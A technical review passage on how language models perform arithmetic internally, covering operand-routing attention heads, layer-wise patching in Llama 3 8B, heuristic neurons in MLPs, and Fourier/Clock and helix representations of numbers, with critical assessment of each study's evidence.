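They then fine-tuned only the 32 most important heads on mathematical problems. Accuracy on SVAMP rose to 55.8%, compared with 50.3% after fine-tuning the whole model. Full fine-tuning also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.0% to 40.5%, while training only the heads left it almost unchanged. The result is useful in practice but is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Training any small set of parameters might protect general knowledge, and a comparison with full fine-tuning can't show that these heads were the right choice.

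A simpler experiment on the first LLaMA 7B also found that few heads matter. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) set each head's parameters to zero in turn and measured accuracy on two-digit arithmetic. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points or less for 976 of the 1,024 heads, and by 10 points or more for only three. Zeroing head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Zeroing head 19 in layer 14 reduced overall accuracy by 12 points but accuracy on addition by only 4, so that head mainly serves other operations.

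### What the logit lens shows of the operands

Baeumel and colleagues looked for the operands at the last token position in GPT-NeoX-20B by applying the logit lens twice in each layer, once after attention added its output and once after the MLP did. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, between 87% and 99% of the probability was on numbers. The first operand was the most probable token at some layer in 49% of the larger sums, and the second operand in 45%. Neither operand was among the top predictions after any MLP. This fits the view that attention brings in the operands and MLPs do something else with them.

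In 64% of the problems, however, only one of the two operands became the top prediction at any point. The model still solves 79% of these sums, which requires both operands. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, with one operand arriving in a visible form as the argument while the other is present in a less visible form and gradually changes into the result. A simpler possibility is that both arrive in the same way and the lens misses one, since it only detects information that the output layer can already translate into a token.

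They also swapped attention outputs between prompts that differed in a single element, such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93, or 78 + 62 and 78 − 62. The swaps had their main effect in layers 12 to 19. Swapping in the layer 14 output from the prompt with the other operator lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The logit lens reliably showed the plus sign only at layer 37, so an operator can evidently influence the answer many layers before the lens shows it. The same may be true of the missing operand.

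### When the last token takes over

If the view is right, the last token should at some point hold all the information needed to compute the answer. Two studies of Llama 3 8B looked for that point.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted the model until they found the least communication between tokens with which it could still calculate. They worked mainly with sums of three numbers and divided the 32 layers into three stages:

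1. In the first 15 layers, no token receives information about the particular numbers at other positions.
2. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to all positions. Every other token can attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token can also attend only to itself and the marker.

For the first stage, they replaced the state of each token with an average over many prompts that have the same token $x_t$ at that position but different numbers elsewhere:

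$$\tilde{h}_t^{(15)} = E\left[h_t^{(15)} \mid x_t\right]$$

The state at an operand still contains that operand, but the state at the last token contains only what all such prompts share, such as the task being addition.

The restricted model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on sums of three numbers. It failed when the waiting period was one layer longer or the transfer period one layer shorter. So the first half of Llama 3 8B does not need to combine the operands, and two layers are enough to bring them together.

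The full model might not work the way the restricted model does, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the full model by blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 (counting from 0) caused a large drop in performance on all eight types of problem, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on six of the eight. The logit lens showed the correct answer emerging around layer 24 in both the full and the restricted model, which also suggests that the two calculate in a similar way.

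The averaging was essential. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways to keep tokens apart in the first 15 layers, such as passing on the original embeddings or letting each token attend only to itself and the marker, and none preserved a single correct answer. They think that the early layers prepare the tokens for arithmetic in general, without exchanging specific numbers between them, and that only the averages preserve this work.

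Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, measured the layer at which control of the answer passes to the last token. The model added numbers with results from 200 to 999, a task it gets right about 99% of the time. Yan replaced the whole residual stream after a given layer, rather than one module's output, either at the last token or at all the other tokens. A patch counted as a success only if the model then gave exactly the source prompt's result.

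| Layer of the patch | Success when replacing the last token | Success when replacing all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 and later | 100% | about 0% |

The change is far clearer than a difference in indirect effect (IE) because the answer itself switches. Controlling the earlier tokens determines the result up to layer 16 but has no effect on it from layer 17 onward.

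Yan also set the output of every attention module to zero from a chosen layer to the end of the model, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. In its table, accuracy is about 0% when the ablation starts at layer 17 and at least 99.9% when it starts at layer 18, while the text describes starting at layer 17 as harmless too. The patching results favour the table. If the last token already had everything it needed after layer 16, replacing its state there should have transferred at least some answers, and it transferred none. The findings of Mamidanna and colleagues also support the table. Their layers 15 and 16 correspond to Yan's 16 and 17 because Yan's main text counts layers from 1, but Yan's appendix appears to count from 0, so the match could be off by one layer.

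Llama 3 8B can finish sums without any attention in roughly the last 15 layers. Only the MLPs add to the residual stream there, so they must complete the answer from what the last token already holds. This is the most direct evidence that MLPs produce the result, but it doesn't show how much of the calculation is left for them at that point. Probes that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same model could pick out the correct answer from layer 16, so part of the calculation may happen almost as soon as the operands arrive.

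### Problems with three operands

When a prompt has three numbers instead of two, a model could compute a partial sum before the last token. For 75 + 16 + 48, it could add 75 and 16 at the position of 16 and later combine the 91 with 48. Or it could move all three numbers to the last token and do all the addition there.

GPT-J answers fewer than 10% of such problems correctly, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 templates. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 0.9% to 39.7%. Before fine-tuning, the only large MLP effects were in the early layers at the operands and in the last layer at the last token. Afterwards, the MLPs in the middle and late layers at the last token also had a clear effect, as they do in problems with two operands, and their RI rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

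The comparison with result-preserving pairs is less clear here. In the fine-tuned model, RI fell from 24.7% to 13.6% when the result stayed the same, so it kept more than half its value, compared with about a ninth in GPT-J on two operands. The late MLPs of the fine-tuned model may therefore still be processing operands or intermediate results. The model also gets 60% of the problems wrong, so it may not have a clean procedure for solving them.

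GPT-NeoX-20B also fails on problems with three operands. Baeumel and colleagues gave it 400 problems such as "75 + 16 - 48", and its accuracy was at most 12% on any combination of operators. In 62% of the problems, the logit lens showed at most one of the three operands as a top prediction at the last token. They take this as a sign that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last token.

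This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The lens also missed one operand in many two-operand problems that the model can solve, so an operand may be present even when the lens does not show it. At least 88% of the answers were wrong, so the model failed at least a quarter of the problems even though two or more operands were visible.

Llama 3 8B, by contrast, answers 99.4% of three-number additions correctly, and Mamidanna and colleagues could trace how the numbers reach the last token. The two transfer layers together have 64 heads. With the 59 least important removed, the restricted model was still right 95.5% of the time, but removing three more cut its accuracy to 8.5%. Of the five most important heads, one attends to the first operand, one to the second and one to the third. Removing the same 59 heads from the full model left its accuracy at 98.8%.

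So the model does not need to compute 75 + 16 before the last token. It can bring all three numbers to that token within two layers and calculate there. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings on two-step factual questions, where models resolve the first step in earlier layers and the second in later ones.

### Where the division is less clear

The short transfer that works for three-number additions does not work equally well for other problems. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's correct answers that the restricted version keeps.

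| Prompt | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| A + B = | 85.4% |
| A − B = | 98.7% |
| A × B = | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B = | 88.7% |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.5% |
| A Python program that prints a + b | 0.1% |

The model keeps every answer when the same sum is written in words, so addition itself can't explain the lower value for "A + B =". The model loses more answers on multiplication, and the restricted Llama 3.1 8B keeps only about half of the correct products. Some of the information needed for multiplication may therefore take another route or arrive in other layers.

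The word problem and the program are a more serious limit. The full model solves more than 99% of both, and the sums are no harder than before. But the model first has to work out from the text what to add, and it can't do that if no information passes between tokens for 15 layers. The heads that carry operands may still contribute, since removing such heads from LLaMA2-7B also hurt its performance on word problems, but they are not enough on their own.

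Older models also need a longer transfer. The best restricted version of GPT-J waits for 9 layers and then uses 8 transfer layers, which overlap with those where Stolfo and colleagues found strong attention effects. It keeps 64.7% of the correct additions and 44.0% of the correct divisions. The figures for Pythia-6.9B are similar. In these models, the boundary between bringing the numbers together and calculating with them is much less sharp than in Llama 3 8B.

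GPT-2 XL, which solves 8% of the small additions and none of the larger ones, shows no such boundary. Baeumel and colleagues found that its intermediate predictions look much the same after attention as after the MLPs, and that the operands appear after both. They suggest that good arithmetic depends on a clear division between the two kinds of module. But they compared only two models, and GPT-NeoX-20B is also more than ten times larger than GPT-2 XL and was trained on different data.

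## The view that the result comes from many simple heuristics

Once the operands have reached the last token, the MLPs there still have to compute 226 − 68 = 158. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the answer comes from many small rules held in single neurons, rather than from one general procedure or recall of stored results. They call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and their order doesn't matter.

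### Finding the components that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without any fine-tuning on arithmetic. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and division ignored remainders, so the answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to test them. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which excluded far more problems in the two older models:

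| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The main results come from Llama 3 8B. Pythia and GPT-J can solve only a minority of the addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, and the findings on these models describe only the problems they can solve. Their division scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

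Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on whole MLPs and attention heads, and their results broadly matched those of Stolfo and colleagues. A few heads bring the operands and operator to the last token, where MLPs produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads serve all four operators, and each copies either the first operand, the operator or the second operand. When the researchers blocked earlier attention from bringing other information to the operand and operator positions, the circuit worked as well as before. The heads therefore seem to deliver the operands and operator separately, without any partial result.

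The next test measured the circuit's faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means it does as well as the complete model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. With a separate set of heads for each operator, scores ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but it could get more than 4% of the answers wrong, because faithfulness is not the same as accuracy.

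### From layers to single neurons

Probes could extract the correct answer only at the last token and from layer 16 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on the MLPs in the second half of the model. They patched each neuron there separately and found that very few had a large effect. They then kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. Faithfulness remained high. They left the MLPs in the first half intact, so the test shows that few neurons are needed for the final stage but gives less evidence about how the model prepares the operands.

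Each operator has its own list of 3,200 important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the neurons on each list are unique to that operator, so they treat the four operators as separate circuits. The 45% appears to come from a measure of overlap between pairs of lists. On average, 54% of the neurons that appear on at least one of the two lists appear on both. But two lists of 3,200 with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list. At most about 30% of each list would then be unique to its operator, so the operators have more in common than the 45% figure implies.

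### What a single neuron contributes

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each neuron in an MLP works like a memory entry with a key and a value. The key is a vector that the MLP compares with the incoming state, and a good match gives a high activation $k_n$. The value is a vector $v_n$ that the neuron scales by $k_n$ and adds to the residual stream. In ordinary text, a key may match a topic or a phrase, and the value raises the scores of words likely to follow.

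Nikankin and colleagues apply this idea to numbers. If we ignore the final layer normalisation, a neuron changes the logit of 158 directly by:

$$\Delta z_{158} = k_n \,(u_{158} \cdot v_n)$$

They plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands to find out what it responds to, and applied the logit lens to its value vector to find out which answers it promotes. The neuron in layer 24 that promotes 158 in the running example responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. More than 4,200 subtractions with operands up to 300 fit this description, so the neuron is much more general than a stored answer to one problem, and too general to give the answer alone.

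By inspecting such plots, Nikankin and colleagues identified five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270; raises 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Products divisible by 13; raises 585, 936 and 546 |
| Pattern | Certain digits appear in an operand or the result | Sums with 6 as the tens digit; raises 164, 163 and 464 |
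| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | Subtractions such as 68 − 68; raises 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its value vector raises results that fit the rule. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its value vector often provides information for later layers instead of favouring particular answers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 is active on additions with small operands, but the numbers it raises most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection with such sums. Indirect heuristics could supply the information that direct ones use, such as whether each operand is even, which a neuron that responds to even results depends on.

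Some of this information is already available in the first MLP, where Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to numbers above 100, to numbers near 17 or 170, and to numbers ending in 8. The attention heads can copy these properties to the last token together with the operand.

### How the rules combine

Rough rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose four neurons are active on "226 - 68 =", and each adds 2 points to the score of every number that fits its rule. These scores are invented, and real neurons don't raise all matching numbers equally.

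| Number | From 150 to 180 | From 130 to 160 | Even | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 157 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 163 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. If nothing else affected the scores, the model would give it about 7.4 times the probability of 148 or 168, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Without the second range, 158, 168 and 178 would tie. The parity rule is not strictly necessary, since every number that ends in 8 is even. But it increases the lead of 158 over 157, and it would help if the last-digit neuron responded only weakly to this problem.

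### Matching neurons to rules

With 3,200 important neurons per operator, Nikankin and colleagues needed an automatic way to match neurons to rules. For the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180", it works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the amount that the neuron's value vector raises the correct answer to that problem.
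3. Count the problems that fit the rule, which gives 4,216 for subtraction with operands from 0 to 300.
4. Take the same number of problems from the top of the neuron's own ranking.
5. Assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of these problems, or 2,530, fit it.

A neuron can match several rules. The method assigned at least one rule to 91% of the important neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to test it against, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating the number of false and missed matches by hand.

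The threshold is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. About 10% of additions have a sum ending in 8, so a neuron unrelated to that digit would match the rule on about 10% of its top problems. But the first operand is even in half of all additions, so an unrelated neuron would match that rule on about 50%. The method also compares each neuron with many possible rules, so a neuron has more chances to match one by accident. The 91% figure therefore shows that most of the neurons resemble some simple rule, but not that the rule fully describes what they do.

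The result also depends on which rules are on the list. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the 320 most important neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B, using only rules about a single digit of the result. The method matched just 66 of them to a rule. This is compatible with the 91%, because Du and colleagues left out ranges, remainders and rules about operands. But when they trained a simple classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons, it identified each digit of the result with more than 90% accuracy. A neuron can evidently carry information about a digit without responding most strongly to problems whose result has that digit.

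Other evidence supports some types of rule more than others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes to the answer for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found at least one neuron whose contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums in at least 90% of comparisons. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but these were less precise and may respond to the approximate size of the sum. They found no such neurons for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, and only one each for division by 2 and 5.

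Rules about the last digit of a sum have good independent support, while many of the possible modulo rules may hardly matter for addition. They could still matter for multiplication, where the ten numbers that the neuron for multiples of 13 promotes most strongly are all divisible by 13. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent heuristics belong to larger groups of neurons, with each group producing one digit of the result.

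### Removing the neurons

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the problems that heuristic applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons with a given label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which the unmodified model answers correctly.

Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit the rule, and usually fell less on the others. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solved most of the matching problems. Some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their rule, and other rules also support the answer to each problem. The invented example has similar redundancy, because 158 still has the highest score without the parity neuron.

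A second test removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, Nikankin and colleagues determined which rules should apply using only the operands and the correct result. For "226 - 68 =", these would include rules for an even first operand and for a result between 150 and 180. They then zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the problem. This held in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

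This is the best evidence for the heuristics account, because the labels predicted which neurons would matter for a particular problem. But the comparison favours the predicted neurons, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the best matches among them and picked the comparison neurons at random. A neuron whose rule does not fit a problem is also likely to be nearly inactive on it, so setting it to zero changes little. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the labels are accurate than that no larger procedure coordinates the neurons.

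Du and colleagues confirmed that such neurons matter in Llama 3 8B. Setting their 320 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons had no effect. They then tried to change the answer in a chosen way, such as from 136 to 137. They used their classifier to rank the neurons by importance for each digit. They set the top 50 neurons for the original last digit to zero, and set the top 50 for the new digit to their average activation on sums ending in that digit.

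Intervening on certain neurons produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases, and a similar procedure for the tens digit worked in 68.1%. These results show that the neurons help determine which digit appears, whereas breaking the model's arithmetic would show only that it needs them. The success rate varied widely between digits. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to 4 worked in only 29.9%. Fully independent digit rules would not explain why the distance between the two digits matters.

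### Why some answers are wrong

A general procedure for subtraction, carried out correctly, would solve every problem, but Llama 3 8B makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a collection of heuristics could fail. Too few neurons might have rules that fit a problem, or the neurons might give too little support to the correct answer. The researchers compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong.

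The problems the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average than those it answered correctly, which rules out the first explanation for this sample. The total support for the correct answer, which depends on each neuron's activation and the tokens its value vector raises, was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that weak support is the main reason for the errors.

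This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The difference was small, and the comparison covered only the correct answer. A model gives a wrong answer when another number scores higher, so the support for that number matters too. In the invented example, 158 could keep all 8 points and still score lower than 168 if another neuron added 3 points to 168.

### How the heuristics develop during training

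Models sometimes learn one method early in training and replace it later. To see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. They started at step 23,000 because the copy from that step was the earliest to do well on arithmetic.

Some of the final model's heuristic neurons already had the same labels in the earliest copy of the model, and the proportion grew gradually in later copies. Earlier copies also contained heuristics that later disappeared, but these were less important. On average, the neurons shared with the final model accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution.

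They then repeated the removal test on each copy with 50 correctly answered problems per operator. At every stage, removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. On the paper's project page, Nikankin and colleagues write that this makes a separate algorithm unlikely.

The result is evidence against the idea that Pythia switched from a different mechanism after step 23,000, but it does not cover earlier steps, when the model was still learning to calculate. The final model solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, so its development may differ from that of a model that calculates well. Llama 3 8B would be a better test, but Meta has not released checkpoints from its training.

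### Limits of the account

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their rules depend on human judgement, because they looked for patterns that people can recognise and then counted the neurons that fit them. They could not identify the patterns of 9% of the important neurons, which may follow rules that are hard to describe in human terms. Some labels are also imprecise because they come from a fixed set. For example, a neuron that responds when the second operand is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

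They also note that all four models represent several digits as one token. A model that receives 226 as one token has to recover the separate digits before it can subtract column by column. A digit-by-digit procedure may be easier to learn for models that split every number into digits, such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, so the same analysis could give a different result for them.

The prompts contained only numerals and symbols. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later found that Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for word problems and Python code.

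## The view that models add by rotating numbers on circles

Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, such as those for even numbers or for results ending in 8, apply at regular intervals along the number line. A property that repeats like this corresponds to a position on a circle, and adding two such positions means adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add this way. The idea comes from research on much smaller networks trained only on addition.

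### The Clock algorithm in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. So 100 + 20 gives 7, just as four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it was trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and began to solve new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

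Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds $a$ and $b$:

1. The number embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each pair gives the coordinates of a point on a circle, and moving from one number to the next turns the point by the angle $w_k$.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two angles into the angle of the sum.
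3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.
4. The output layer adds up these values over all the frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

The second step relies on two identities from trigonometry. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles, they are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
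$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta$$

Both identities multiply a value computed from $a$ by a value computed from $b$. The residual stream only adds vectors, so a module must compute the products. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the attention heads and most of the neurons approximate such products. They named the whole procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later work renamed it the Clock, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

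A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from its neighbours. If the 113 numbers sit in order around one circle, neighbours are 3.2 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the correct one gets 99.8% of its score. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sum of 13, for which 12 and 14 also score highly. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which place neighbouring numbers far apart. If the five had equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

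The evidence that this small network uses the Clock algorithm is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else from the logits cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. But the network's task, unlike ordinary addition, has a circle built in. Small networks can also learn other solutions to the same task, including a rival algorithm called the "Pizza".

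### Size and last digit in GPT-2 XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar patterns in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, with prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". It then solved 99.74% of the sums held back for testing.

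The logit lens showed that the answer emerges gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the predicted number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. Zhou and colleagues then applied the lens to each module's output and found two kinds of contribution. In what they call approximation, a module raises the scores of all numbers close to the correct answer. In what they call classification, it raises the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a given number. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, because 108 is even.

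To separate the two contributions, Zhou and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a module's scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 as a sum of waves. A wave with a long period raises the scores across a broad range of numbers, while a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Among the short periods, those near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. They removed either the long periods, above about 10, or the short ones from the modules' outputs and measured accuracy again.

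| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long-period components in the MLPs, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. The answers were off by less than 6 when the short-period components in attention were removed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention mainly determines its last digit.

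Stolfo and colleagues describe a different division of labour, in which attention carries the operands and MLPs produce the result. In GPT-2 XL, attention seems to produce part of the result itself. The filtering experiment alone can't establish this, because removing short periods from attention may also stop it from passing the operands' last digits to the MLPs. The MLPs also contribute to the answer's last digit, since accuracy falls much further when both kinds of module lose their short periods. GPT-2 XL may also be a special case, as Baeumel and colleagues found no clear boundary between attention and MLPs in this model even without fine-tuning.

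### What the pre-trained embeddings contribute

The short periods are already present in GPT-2 XL's number embeddings, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs them. They trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random values. It reached 94.44% accuracy, but its outputs contained no prominent short periods. It had learned to approximate sums without learning to classify them, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

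The difference was larger for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It solved 53.95% of the test sums when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pre-trained embeddings, kept them fixed and trained the other layers from random values, accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. The embeddings help the model learn to add, but they also group numbers by size, so the experiment does not show that the short periods alone made the difference.

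For *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained new transformers on sums in which every number was a single token. The number embeddings varied with the training method and the random starting values, and they did not reliably contain the periods 2, 5 and 10. Training on addition alone therefore does not always produce circles based on the decimal system. This result does not settle whether such patterns show that embeddings represent numbers.

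Zhou and colleagues also found the short periods in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, when they gave these models four solved examples instead of fine-tuning them. The models' errors were multiples of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal states the researchers could not examine. These errors fit the Fourier account, but a model that calculated each digit separately and got only the tens digit wrong would make the same ones.

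### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the circles with a straight line. A point that moves around a circle and rises steadily at the same time traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Its angle repeats after every full turn, but its height keeps increasing. Their generalised helix has four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and one shared line. It models the representation of the number $a$ at a given layer as:

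$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$
$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

The sines and cosines are Fourier features, and $C$ is a matrix with one column for each of the nine terms. In GPT-J, the helix uses nine numbers to describe a vector of 4,096 entries. One of the nine, the sine with period 2, contributes nothing because it is zero for every whole number.

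Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because they stood out in the spectrum of GPT-J's states after the first layer. The spectrum alone is a fragile basis for this choice, since period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They chose period 100 partly for its strength and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They found the line using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For numbers from 0 to 99, position along the first of these directions increased roughly in proportion to the number. The position jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

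To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark collected the states at the first operand, reduced them to 100 dimensions with PCA, and used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict the reduced states from $B(a)$. Reversing the PCA step turned these coefficients into $C$. A good fit shows only that the states have this shape, so they ran activation patching to test whether the model uses it. They took $a + b$ as the source prompt and $a' + b$ as the base prompt, but inserted the helix's prediction for $a$ instead of the state stored from the source prompt.

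At the most effective layer, inserting the real state raised the logit of the source result by 8.34 on average. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the circles without the line by 6.83. Two alternatives with as many terms as the helix raised it less, the first nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. PCA is a demanding comparison because its directions are fitted to capture the most variation, while the helix must follow a fixed formula.

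Several controls support the result. The helix still beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared, so the formula cannot fit just any set of vectors. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

### Adding 27 and 38

Each circle represents a number as an angle. On the period-10 circle, one step is 36 degrees, so 27 sits at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees after two full turns. The angles for 27 + 38 are:

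| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | Its last two digits are 65 |

On the period-10 circle, 252 degrees and 288 degrees add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. On the period-100 circle, the angles add up to 234 degrees, and dividing by 3.6 degrees per unit gives 65.

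The largest circle seems to make the others unnecessary, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle would turn 65 into 64 or 66. On the period-10 circle neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and on the period-2 circle they are on opposite sides. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its distance from the correct angle, as in the Clock algorithm, and all four count equally:

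| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 165 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The three smaller circles easily rule out 64, which the largest circle hardly distinguishes from 65. Only the largest circle, with period 100, can rule out 75, because a difference of 10 is a whole number of turns on each of the smaller ones.

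The numbers 65 and 165 fall on the same point of every circle, since 100 is also a whole number of turns on all four. Sums of two numbers below 100 go up to 198, so the model needs more information to separate them, which the linear term can provide. That term doesn't need to be very precise, because it only has to show whether the sum is above or below 100. GPT-J may also use a longer wave for this, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons whose effects on the answer scores had a period of 200.

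A straight line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions on this line alone gave the right result for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80% of them. Even small deviations from the line are too large for exact addition, which may be why the model relies on circles.

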